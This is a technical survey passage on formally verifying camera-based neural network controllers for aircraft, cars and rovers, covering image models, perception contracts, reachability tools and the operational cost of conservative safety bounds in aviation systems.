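Rain, glare and worn markings each change many pixels by a large amount, but in a pattern. Glare whitens a whole patch of the image, and wear removes part of a line and leaves the rest unchanged. A small per-pixel bound δ excludes these changes, although it admits patterns of faint noise that a camera may never record. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, add that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so a per-pixel bound that covered it would be too loose to prove anything. A proof with a small δ is still useful against electronic noise, but it provides no evidence of how the controller will behave in bad weather.

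### Modelling the geometry of the scene

Estornell and colleagues replace the pixel-wise bound with a model of how the image forms. They divide a scene into a fixed background and separate objects. Each object has its own picture and a mask that marks which pixels it covers, and the state of the system determines how far each picture moves or turns. For two objects, the value of a pixel is

α₂Y₂ + (1 − α₂)(α₁Y₁ + (1 − α₁)Y₀)

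where Y₀ is the background, Y₁ and Y₂ are the pictures of the objects, and α₁ and α₂ are their masks, equal to 1 where an object covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere. The second object hides the first wherever they overlap.

An uncertain state, such as an arm at an angle of 45 to 50 degrees, now gives a definite set of images. The method bounds each pixel between two linear functions of the angle, combines these bounds with the formula above, and carries the result through the controller and the dynamics to bound the next state. This final bound is sound for the modelled scene and can be computed without listing the images.

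They tested it on three standard simulated tasks: a swinging pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, an arm with two joints. The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets stayed useful for several time steps. Earlier methods could not produce a sound set for the cart or Acrobot under such movements, even one step ahead. The bounds loosened over longer horizons, most noticeably for Acrobot's second arm, whose position in the image depends on both joints.

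The new assumption is that every image consists of known pictures of known objects, moved in known ways. This holds in a simulator that builds its images that way. It can fail on a real runway, where a puddle's appearance changes with the sky it reflects and tyre marks accumulate. Estornell and colleagues accept that real-world use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. An aircraft could partly check the assumption in service by searching for a state whose modelled image matches the camera's. If no state matched, the model would be wrong for that image. A match would be weaker evidence that the model is right, because a wrong state might also produce one.

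### Image generators inside the proof

Stains, shadows and worn paint are hard to describe with geometry, but a network such as the image generator of Katz and colleagues can learn them from examples. Their generator takes the aircraft's state and two extra numbers that represent everything else that can vary, such as which part of a centreline dash is in view.

To make the calculation possible, Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey images of 8 × 16 and replaced the original generator with a smaller network, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) describe in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Katz and colleagues also found that extreme values of the two extra numbers often produced flawed images, so they narrowed the permitted range from ±1 to ±0.8.

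They tested the generator by calculating how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. They found that an alternative generator had left out large parts of the centreline dashes. But even the better generator was unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not apply to the images the generator was trained on. As future work, they suggest adding a small pixel-wise allowance around each generated image, which would close that gap but would not cover an image unlike any in the training set.

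Later researchers studied a harder scene, in which a car approaching a stationary obstacle has to stop. The camera supplies the distance, and the controller receives the true speed. The starting states, divided into 10,000 cells, cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. Cai and colleagues used an image generator with four extra numbers, each limited to ±0.01, but nobody can say what weather or light that range represents.

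In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used a colour version of the task and replaced those four numbers with a physical quantity, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They trained this model on images from 150 simulated drives and tested it on 50 others. They also combined several methods of analysis, including one that works backwards from a collision.

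| Image model and analysis | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision found | Undecided | Processor time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with sun height, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed nearly all of the undecided cells in the last row. Camera errors also don't account for all the collisions. At the benchmark's strongest braking, 7.93 m/s², a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. From nearly a third of the starting states, no controller could stop in time, even with a perfect camera.

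These results weaken the objection that image-based loops are too complex to analyse, but they do much less to show that the analysis applies to a real camera. On images not used in training, the colour model's typical pixel error was about 12% of the full range from black to white. Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They also had to replace the original perception network with one that is easier to analyse. In a separate comparison, a network of the original size measured distances more than twice as accurately as the simpler one, but in about 10 GPU-hours they could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 with the simpler one.

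A proof that uses an image generator assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera will capture in service. A car can check part of this assumption if one of the generator's inputs is a physical variable, such as the height of the sun. The car can calculate that height from its clock and position, and refuse to rely on the proof when the sun is outside the permitted range. It cannot check in the same way that nothing else affects the image. The generator has no variable for fog or rain, so the proof does not cover them.

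### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts from the controller instead of the image. Engineers work out which readings the controller can tolerate in each state, then test whether the perception system delivers them. Miao and colleagues define the contract as a rule M that assigns a set of permitted readings to every true state x. For a safe region R and a stated range of environments, it must satisfy two conditions:

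- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment in the range, the actual reading belongs to M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller receives any reading in M(x), the next state is still in R.

Correctness involves no images, so engineers can prove it by ordinary means. For the taxiing aircraft, a contract might permit constant errors of up to 3 metres and 5 degrees, which leave it 4 metres of margin. Conformance is harder to prove because it depends on images. Researchers check it only on recorded data and rely on experts to name the environmental factors that matter.

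A moving vehicle can't check conformance directly because it doesn't know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse, inferring from each reading all the states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous one. If a camera reports a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, and the true gap could be anything from 16 to 24, the controller acts as if it were 16.

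They tested this on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance. Three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather gave 54 scenarios. With perfect sensing, the car completed all of them safely. With two common perception networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the true state was at some point outside the inferred set, so conformance had failed.

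Of those 12 failures, one occurred in the second-heaviest of the five fog and rain settings and four occurred in the next, milder setting. Engineers therefore can't assume that a system that passes in thick fog will also pass in thinner fog.

In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), Ghosh, Pant and colleagues build the list of tolerated sensing errors and the controller together. They first design a controller assuming nearly perfect perception. A search program then looks for simulated runs in which the controller fails. They group the sensing errors from those runs, fit upper and lower limits to each group, redesign the controller to tolerate errors within those limits, and repeat the search until it finds no more failures.

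In the lane-keeping example, the car has an accurate heading but only a camera estimate of its distance from the lane centre. The first controller responded more strongly to the distance than to the heading. Data from only 11 failed runs led to a new controller that responds about six times as strongly to the heading. The failures were rare cases that had not appeared in uniformly random simulations.

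In the braking example, a car has to stop before a row of traffic cones without being hit from behind. The first controller used any distance estimate below 25 metres. It failed when the cones were much farther away than the network estimated, because the car braked too early and was hit from behind. In the next round, the few remaining failures all involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final controller, based on 40 failures, uses the estimate only below 16.5 metres and otherwise slows to a moderate speed once the network detects cones. Beyond 35.2 metres, the network could miss the cones.

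The controller passed the search even though the error could be infinite at long range, because it ignored the estimate there. This is a good answer to the claim that the largest error is too big to use, since the largest error matters only in the states where the controller relies on the reading.

The search method used by Ghosh and colleagues is a poor answer to the claim that nobody can specify the inputs. Wherever the search has found no failures, they set the sensing error to zero, which is the most optimistic choice. They acknowledge that finding no counterexample does not prove the controller safe. They assume that the search has found every kind of error that matters, and if that is wrong, it will become apparent in service only when a vehicle encounters an error the search missed.

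### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers who cannot list the inputs that a bound covers may still be able to recognise an input that it does not cover. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The averaging method of Dean and Recht almost includes such a detector, because its error bound depends on how many similar training images exist, and an image with no similar training images has no bound. The system could compute most of that bound as it runs, but engineers would still have to supply a limit on how quickly the state can change from one image to a similar one, and that limit is difficult to measure.

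*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls making sure that inputs match the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". The report comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops learned perception for aircraft, and is not binding guidance. Checking inputs this way is also the most direct answer to the claim that conditions change, because the other methods fix their image model or contract before approval. Adaptive conformal methods can also adjust to change, but they need the true state to detect when a bound has failed.

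A network may still interpret an unfamiliar image correctly. A new advertisement beside the runway, for example, may be harmless. Networks can also make errors on images of ordinary objects. The broken-down car near the cones confused the network only because the car and cones were similar in colour, so a detector that looked for unfamiliar images might well have missed it.

The inferred sets of Miao and colleagues give some idea of how often a learned warning can fail. The sets are supposed to widen when perception is unreliable, although they do not directly detect unfamiliar images. On test data from scenarios outside the training data, they contained the true state 91.2% of the time, and in the other 8.8% the controller was relying on a set that excluded the true state.

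A detector for aircraft would have to miss far fewer failures. If one flight hour in 1,000 brings conditions unlike the training data, and the perception network fails dangerously in all of them, a miss rate of 8.8% would lead to an undetected failure about once in 11,000 hours. To meet the target of one hazardous failure in 10 million flight hours, the detector could miss no more than one such case in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent tests in unfamiliar situations with no misses, and those situations would have to be representative of ones the engineers had not foreseen.

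## How much looser computed bounds are than the true worst case

Even with a good sensing-error bound, engineers may compute a worst case that reaches the failure set. The controller may really be unsafe, but the result may also overstate the danger. The computation may be loose, so that the computed set contains states the model could never reach, or the assumptions may be pessimistic, so that the model includes errors a real camera would never make. More computing time or a better algorithm can tighten a loose computation but cannot correct a pessimistic assumption, because even an exact calculation would include those errors.

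### Loose computations

Relaxation is one cause of looseness, because the straight lines that tools draw around a neuron's graph admit outputs the neuron cannot produce. The tools also have to enclose the vehicle's own equations. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses each nonlinear term between two flat surfaces, splits the region when the result is too loose, and proves that splitting never makes the enclosure worse. Splitting quickly tightens the enclosure of a smooth curve. For example, a straight line across the graph of x² from 0 to 2 lies up to 1 above the curve, while separate lines across the two halves lie at most 0.25 above it. But halving the range of every variable in a six-variable state divides each region into 64.

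Bounds also loosen when a tool has to enclose the true set in a simpler shape at every step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Suppose the true set of positions is a square 1 metre wide, and the dynamics rotate it by 45 degrees at every step. The square never grows, and after eight steps it returns to its starting position. A tool that stores only upright boxes must enclose the rotated square in a box √2 times as wide, then rotate and enclose that box at the next step. After eight steps the box is 16 metres wide and has 256 times the true area.

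Splitting the original square into 100 small ones reduces the final width from 16 metres to 2.5, and splitting it into 10,000 reduces it to 1.15. Analysing all eight steps together would remove all the excess, since eight turns of 45 degrees leave the square unchanged. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that analysing several steps together gives tighter bounds than analysing them one at a time, although computing exact reachable sets for nonlinear systems with network controllers remains intractable. For the image-based taxiing problem, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* reports much less excess at the second step when the tool analyses two steps together. However, each extra step adds another copy of the eight-layer network and two more unknown inputs to the image generator.

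This growth can occur even when the enclosure at each step is tight. The method in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses the dynamics tightly and represents the network in a form suited to exact optimisation, but repeating the one-step calculation can still produce a coarse result.

### Pessimistic assumptions

The taxiing aircraft's deviation from the centreline can depend heavily on how the sensing error is assumed to vary between images. Suppose its position estimate is always wrong by 6 metres, its heading estimate is perfect, and it takes 10 images a second and adjusts its steering after each one. If the error always points the same way, the aircraft settles 6 metres from the centreline. If the error points left or right at random in each image, a linear approximation gives a typical deviation of about half a metre, because most of the wrong steering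 commands cancel out.

A worst-case analysis has to assume the first pattern, because a 6-metre bound doesn't rule it out. Limiting how fast the error may change would hardly help, since the worst pattern for this steering law is almost constant. Evidence about how long errors last would help much more. If large errors never lasted longer than 2 seconds, with long gaps between them, the same 6-metre bound would allow a deviation of only about 1.2 metres.

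Most analyses also apply one error bound to every state. If the network makes its largest errors near the runway's edge, the analysis assumes that equally large errors can occur on the centreline. State-dependent bounds avoid this. When position and heading have separate bounds, the analysis assumes that both errors can reach their limits at once. If they never do so in the same image, the network is safer than the result suggests.

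The image model for emergency braking is a less obvious source of looseness. Akinwande and colleagues kept the sun at a fixed height during each simulated drive when they collected training images, but their proof lets the height take any permitted value independently at every step. The controller takes 20 steps a second, so the proof covers drives in which the sun is on the horizon in one image and overhead a twentieth of a second later. This makes a successful proof stronger than necessary, but it could also leave a safe starting state unproved, however much computing is used.

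### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

To measure how loose a computed bound is, engineers need a nearly exact answer to compare it with. For small problems, they can get one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates a safety value at every point of a grid of states instead of enclosing sets in boxes. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes this method as a two-player game in which the worst disturbances push the system out of the safe set while the controller acts to keep it inside.

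The analyst first chooses a function l(x) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the taxiing aircraft, l can be the remaining distance to the runway's edge, 10 − |p|. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the vehicle will reach between time t and the end of the period, if both players make their best moves. At the end of the period V equals l, and the computer works backwards from there:

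V(x, t) = min { l(x), max over u of (min over d of V(next x, t + Δt)) }

Here u is the controller's command and d is the disturbance. Every state with V ≤ 0 is unsafe, because some disturbance forces the vehicle into the failure set whatever the controller does. Suppose a disturbance can push a vehicle outwards at up to 1 metre per second and the controller can push back at 0.5. The vehicle can then still drift outwards at 0.5 metres per second. If it starts 8 metres from the line and the failure set begins at 10, it can cover the remaining 2 metres in 4 seconds, so V is positive for periods shorter than 4 seconds and zero at 4.

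Sensing error does not fit this game because the formula picks the best command for the true state, which a controller with a faulty sensor doesn't know. A full solution would have to find the best command given all the sensor readings so far, which is much harder. Lin and colleagues leave that to future work and analyse a controller that has already been designed.

Once the controller is fixed, it has no choices left to make. If π is the rule that turns an estimate into a command, and f describes how the vehicle moves, the whole loop becomes

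rate of change of x = f(x, π(x + e), d)

The sensing error e now enters the formula as a disturbance with known limits, like wind. The maximum over u disappears, and the computer only has to find the most harmful e and d at each point. The result applies only to that controller, so if it is unsafe, another controller with the same sensor might still be safe.

Lin and colleagues can find the most harmful error exactly when the controller is a simple steering law. When it is a neural network, they compute the range of commands it could issue under any permitted error and assume the worst command in that range occurs. This makes the result conservative, by an amount that depends on how tightly they can bound the network's output.

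### The taxiing aircraft

Lin and colleagues applied the method to the taxiing aircraft, which starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and must stay within 10 metres of it for 20 seconds. The original controller is the steering law from the first section, with its gains converted to radians. Lin and colleagues set bounds that covered different shares of the errors its perception network had made on a test set of images from the X-Plane flight simulator.

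The starting state was proved safe for bounds covering up to 0.9968 of the observed errors, but at 0.997 the original controller was unsafe. Each bound took at most 2 seconds of computation on a grid of about a million points. The worst error could be calculated exactly, so the unsafe result is not an artefact of a relaxed network or a growing box. Under the assumptions, some sequence of permitted errors takes the aircraft off the runway.

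The grid itself adds a small numerical error because its points are 22 centimetres and about 0.6 degrees apart. Engineers can check such errors on problems with known answers. Mitchell's *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution* describes one, a game with an almost exact formula for its unsafe set.

Lin and colleagues then tried other combinations of steering gains and found some that kept the aircraft safe at a coverage of 0.997. By a rough calculation, if the camera's error is at most 7 metres in position and 5 degrees in heading, the original gains of 0.74 for position and 0.44 for heading give a worst deviation of about 10.1 metres. With the same camera errors, raising the gains to 1.5 and 0.6 reduces it to about 9.2 metres. The stronger response to position reduces the sideways shift caused by heading errors, and the stronger response to heading prevents over-correction.

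A coverage of 0.9968 means that about 32 in 10,000 test errors fall outside the bounds, not that the aircraft is safe 99.68% of the time. If errors were independent and the camera took 10 images a second, a 20-second run would have 200 images and an average of 0.64 errors outside the bounds. About 47% of runs would have at least one such error. At one image a second, the rate in the version of the task that Katz and colleagues analysed, about 6% of runs would.

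Lin and colleagues compute separate bounds for position and heading but do not say whether the coverage applies to both together or to each separately. If it applies to each, errors could exceed at least one bound in up to 64 of every 10,000 images, and up to 72% of runs at 10 images a second would include at least one such image.

An exceedance need not cause an accident. In the linear approximation, a single image with a position error of 20 metres moves the aircraft by only about 0.2 metres if the next image corrects it a tenth of a second later. But the proof no longer applies to that run. Errors in successive images are unlikely to be independent. If exceedances always came in groups of ten consecutive images, only about 6% of runs would contain any, but the aircraft would steer wrongly for a full second during each group.

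### The rover

The second case is a simulated rover inspired by NASA's Endurance concept for long drives during the lunar night. It moves at 1 metre per second and estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the permitted error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis and by about 1.1 degrees per second in heading. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

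Lin and colleagues compared a conventional planner, stored as a table of commands, with a network trained to imitate it. They could check every possible command for the planner, but used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output at 100 million combinations of state and time, which took about 30 minutes. The unsafe sets were consistently larger for the network than for the planner. They attribute this both to imperfect imitation, which is a real weakness of the network, and to loose bounds on its output, which are not, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

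For the planner, the exact calculation also produced sequences of sensing errors that lead to a collision. These sequences start from unsafe states that the 10,000 random runs described in the first section missed. An engineer can replay a sequence to confirm that the danger exists in the model.

The same calculation can be used to decide when the rover turns on its lights. For each state, the researchers found how long the rover could drive in the dark before it might enter a region from which even perfect sensing could not save it. The rover needs its lights only near the end of that time. The network controller has to turn them on slightly earlier than the planner does, so in this case any looseness in its bounds uses some extra energy instead of making the proof fail.

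### Comparison with a set-based tool

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that encloses reachable states in geometric shapes. Both methods analysed the same network, which had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and steered a rover towards a goal with one round obstacle in the way. Sensing errors could reach 0.5 metres along each axis and 0.1 radians in heading. The volumes below are areas multiplied by ranges of heading, in square metres times radians. The obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and is unsafe at every heading, so it adds π × 2π = 19.7 to each volume, which the last column excludes.

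| Horizon | Unsafe set, Lin and colleagues | Unsafe set, NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect, which builds up as NNV replaces the set with a box at every step. But the last column suggests that the ratio rises mainly because the obstacle makes up a shrinking share of both totals. NNV added about four times as much unsafe space as the grid method in the first half second, and in this test that proportion did not grow afterwards. Wrapping may still explain why NNV added more.

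NNV can run without drawing a new box at every step. This reduced the ratio at 1 second from 2.38 to 2.04, but the number of separate sets grew exponentially, making the calculation intractable beyond about 1 second. The ordinary NNV run took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor.

These ratios do not measure the distance from the true worst case. Like NNV, the grid method used bounds on the network's output, so its unsafe set may also be too large, and NNV may overestimate the true set by more than the table indicates. The test is small and suits a grid because the rover has only three state variables.

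### Why grids work only for small systems

A grid with 101 points per variable has about a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. If the work grew only in proportion to the number of points, the 2-second taxiing calculation would take 24 days with six variables, and storing one value per point would take about 4 terabytes. A quadrotor model with 12 state variables would need more than 10²⁴ points, which no computer could store. A coarser grid saves memory but increases the numerical error.

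In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe a decade of applications to "many small-scale systems". Lin and colleagues suggest using learned approximations for larger systems. But a proof based on an approximate value function would need a bound on the approximation error.

The camera adds little to the size of the grid because Lin and colleagues represent perception as an additive error with fixed limits, so the number of pixels doesn't affect the number of state variables. The resulting bound is pessimistic, as described earlier, because it allows any error within the limits to occur in any state. Modeling the images themselves can avoid some of this pessimism, but it requires computing bounds for a large network.

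### When more computing was enough

In the emergency-braking problem from the previous section, the earlier verifier left 3,868 groups of starting states undecided with the grey image generator. Akinwande and colleagues proved 3,867 of them safe and found a collision in the remaining one. Nearly all the uncertainty had therefore come from looseness in the earlier verifier's computation, not from the controller or the image model.

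Their procedure spent most of its computing time on the groups that the earlier verifier had left undecided, which took about 1,030 GPU-hours, or about 16 minutes each. It took less than 10 GPU-hours, or about 13 seconds each, to prove the 2,669 groups that the earlier verifier had also proved safe.

Ordinary forward analysis proved 2,208 of the 3,867 newly cleared groups safe. Adjusting the relaxations and splitting the problem added 551. Another 1,105 needed a method that combines forward and backward analysis, which also proved safe every group that the earlier verifier had. This method follows the reachable set forwards for part of the run, then calculates backwards from a collision to find every state that could still lead to one in the remaining time. If the two sets do not overlap, the car is safe. Each calculation covers a shorter period, so its error has less time to build up.

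Analysing several steps together proved only three more groups safe. That is surprisingly few for a technique designed to prevent error from building up, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet found out why. The best method for one control loop may therefore help little with another.

In the 2026 closed-loop competition, the tool CORA could not resolve a problem in which a network with two layers of 256 neurons steers one spacecraft towards another and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on distance. The motion looked stable in simulations, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed reachable set "explodes over time". The problem also leaves very little room for a loose bound, because the fastest permitted starting state at the shortest distance has a speed of 0.396 metres per second and the limit there is 0.403.

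CORA proved 14 of the competition's 23 cases, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. One of the proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only 2.6% of the original set of starting states, because the CORA team had to reduce the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size.

Designers can also train a controller to be easier to analyse. In another task from the competition, a robot drives around an obstacle to a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to prove a conventionally trained network safe and had to split the problem repeatedly. It took 2.3 seconds for a network of the same size trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. Both controllers were safe, so a failure to prove this within a short time limit would have reflected the training method more than any risk of hitting the obstacle.

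### Comparing the proof with a search

Engineers usually cannot calculate the exact worst case, but they can enclose it between two numbers. Let B be the bound from a sound proof and S the worst outcome that a search has found. The true worst case W then satisfies

S ≤ W ≤ B

so the proof exceeds the true worst case by at most B − S. Both numbers must use the same starting states, time period and limits on sensing error. Otherwise the gap would mix loose computation with differences in the assumptions.

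For an aircraft with 10 metres of room, the comparison could come out in several ways.

| Worst deviation found by search | Proved bound | What engineers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 8 m | The aircraft stays on the runway under the stated assumptions |
| 4 m | 12 m | The bound may be loose, or the search may have missed a failure |
| 9.5 m | 10.5 m | The margin is at most 0.5 m, however much computing they add |
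| 10.5 m | 12 m | Permitted errors really can take the aircraft off the runway |

In the second row, the engineers should split the problem further, analyse several steps together or work backwards from the failure set before considering a redesign of the controller. They should also search harder for a failure. In the fourth row, seeking a tighter proof would waste computing time because no sound method could prove the controller safe.

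Searching for failures before attempting a proof also saves effort. The developers of CORA begin with random simulations and attempt a proof only if none of them breaks the rules. They repeat any run that breaks the rules with a sound calculation, in case rounding caused the violation. Akinwande and colleagues sample each group of starting states before trying to prove it safe, and recheck any collision with higher-precision arithmetic. In their experiments, random sampling found most of the failures.

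Random sampling can badly underestimate the true worst case when reaching it requires sensing errors to act together over a long time. Suppose the taxiing aircraft takes 10 images a second, and its 6-metre position error points left or right at random in each one. In 10,000 runs of 20 seconds, the aircraft would probably never stray more than 2.5 metres from the line, but the true worst case is about 6 metres. An engineer who had proved a bound of 6.1 metres could wrongly conclude from these runs that the bound was far too loose.

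A useful search therefore has to target harmful sequences. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes an algorithm that finds sequences of image disturbances that steer a simulated aircraft off a taxiway. The algorithm uses network-verification tools to search over a few numbers instead of every pixel. Engineers can also try simple patterns, such as an error that stays at its limit or changes sign whenever the controller over-corrects. In the taxiing example, holding the error constant finds the 6-metre deviation in a single run.

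The failing sequence that a search finds also helps engineers judge the assumptions. If a collision requires the sun to jump across the sky between images, they can limit its movement and repeat the analysis. If the aircraft leaves the runway only when the network makes a 7-metre error in the same direction for 15 seconds, they can check whether such errors occur in recorded runs. If they exclude a sequence only because it looks unlikely, the worst-case claim becomes a probability claim, and they need evidence of how unlikely the sequence is.

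For the original taxiing controller at a coverage of 0.997, the calculation was already exact apart from the grid, so more computing would not make the controller safe. Lin and colleagues retuned the steering law. Engineers could also improve the network or collect evidence that its largest errors do not persist long enough to push the aircraft off the runway.

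## What conservative bounds cost in service

Engineers who fall back on a loose bound often argue that it does no harm because, if it is sound, the worst it can do is make a vehicle stop, turn back or hand over control when it doesn't need to. Aviation has decades of experience with systems that sometimes intervene needlessly, most of them not learned. Satellite navigation, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance and airliners' collision-avoidance equipment all run conventional software, but they are still useful evidence because a needless intervention affects the operator in the same way whatever kind of software caused it.

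### Approaches that satellite navigation rules out

Pilots cannot use an approach when the WAAS protection level exceeds the alert limit. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers receivers at fixed sites for the last three months of 2025. Its 99% column gives the value that the vertical protection level stayed below 99% of the time.

| Site | 95% vertical error | 99% vertical protection level | LPV available (limit 50 m) | LPV-200 available (limit 35 m) |
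|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.3 m | 22 m | 100% | 100% |
| Los Angeles | 1.3 m | 31 m | 100% | 99.97% |
| Barrow, Alaska | 2.0 m | 34 m | 99.46% | 98.93% |
| Iqaluit, northern Canada | 2.3 m | 99 m | 96.66% | 92.64% |
| Mexico City | 1.9 m | 54 m | 97.73% | 87.47% |

In Atlanta the wide bound caused no loss of service, because it still fit within 35 metres. In Mexico City, near the edge of the network, LPV-200 was unavailable for the equivalent of eleven and a half days. Service there failed 823 times, often enough to interrupt about one in 55 approaches within 150 seconds of their start. The approaches are theoretical ones at a receiver site, because the FAA does not count the flights affected.

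The last two columns also show how a larger bound affects availability. Both services use the same protection levels and differ only in the vertical limit. Comparing a protection level with 35 metres has the same effect as enlarging it by 43% and comparing it with 50 metres. If every vertical protection level grew by 43%, ordinary LPV approaches would therefore be available 87.5% of the time in Mexico City instead of 97.7%, while availability in Atlanta would barely change.

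Most of the lost service came from disturbances in the ionosphere, during which WAAS widens its bounds by design. On 3 December a disturbance produced the quarter's largest vertical error during LPV service, 11.1 metres at Iqaluit, when the protection level was about 45 metres. Widening the bound was reasonable, but it ruled out LPV-200 even though the error was less than a third of the LPV-200 limit. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary May 2026* (2026) also found significant degradation in Asian and Australasian systems under only moderate space weather.

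In return, WAAS has produced no hazardously misleading position since it became available to the public in August 2000, according to the FAA. The FAA defines such a position as one whose error exceeds the protection level and goes uncorrected for 6.2 seconds.

### The F-16's nuisance budget

Fighter pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so its designers had to make it acceptable to pilots. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions.

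Simple arithmetic supports that order. A system that can prevent 98% of ground collisions, and that pilots always leave on, saves more aircraft than a more cautious version that can prevent 99.9% but that pilots switch off for more than about 2% of their flying. This assumes that collision threats are equally common during that time.

The designers therefore had to find out how early a recovery could begin before pilots objected. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. These tests established the earliest moment at which an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance. The latest possible moment is when the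 hardest recovery would just clear the ground. The time between the two is the nuisance budget, and the system must begin its recovery within it.

Sensing error uses up this budget. If the aircraft's measured height could be wrong by 100 feet, the system must act as though the ground were 100 feet closer. This makes little difference in a steep dive, but in a shallow descent at 50 feet per second it brings the recovery forward by 2 seconds, which may be more than a pilot will accept. The tests Skoog describes were meant partly to measure how much the navigation system, the terrain map and the autopilot each contributed to the total error.

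Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, define an acceptable recovery strictly. The aircraft's closest distance to the terrain must equal the chosen safety buffer, and at least one control must stay at its permitted maximum until that point. A gentle recovery with room to spare fails this test because the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder.

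Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Test pilots are a small and unusual group, but these pilots had flown with the system extensively. Better engineering can reduce nuisances without reducing protection. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that changes after 2010, including adjustments to altitude buffers and trajectory predictions, widened the system's protection and made nuisances less likely.

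### False activations in light aircraft

A ground-collision avoidance system for light aircraft can protect well in simulation and still intervene too often for ordinary flying. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) report that the system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They then ran its software on position reports from 8,241 flight segments by Cessna 172s, totaling 3,377 hours. It would have taken control 6,757 times, or about once every half hour, and at least once in about a third of the segments.

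Some activations were justified, for example when a pilot practised emergency landings. But many occurred as aircraft approached a runway or practised landing and taking off again. Noisy GPS data sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway instead of on it, outside the zone where the software suppresses activations. The recordings contained at most one position per second and no wind data, so an installed system might perform better.

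Even a much lower rate would be hard to tolerate, because real threats are so rare. If a pilot needed the system once in 100,000 hours, for example, the measured rate would mean about 200,000 activations for each one needed. Hook and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots soon ignored or disabled older ground warnings. They also warn that an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft.

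### TCAS II and ACAS X

Airliners carry TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. It extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line and applies fixed rules. Its successor, ACAS X, accounts for many possible future paths and balances the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of an alert. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, looks up its advice in a table and does not use the neural networks that replaced the table in the ACAS Xu prototype.

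EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared the two in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The encounters came from a statistical model of European traffic built from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer instructions to climb or descend. It also gave a 16% to 24% greater safety benefit when pilots followed the instructions, and about 47% more when one pilot did not.

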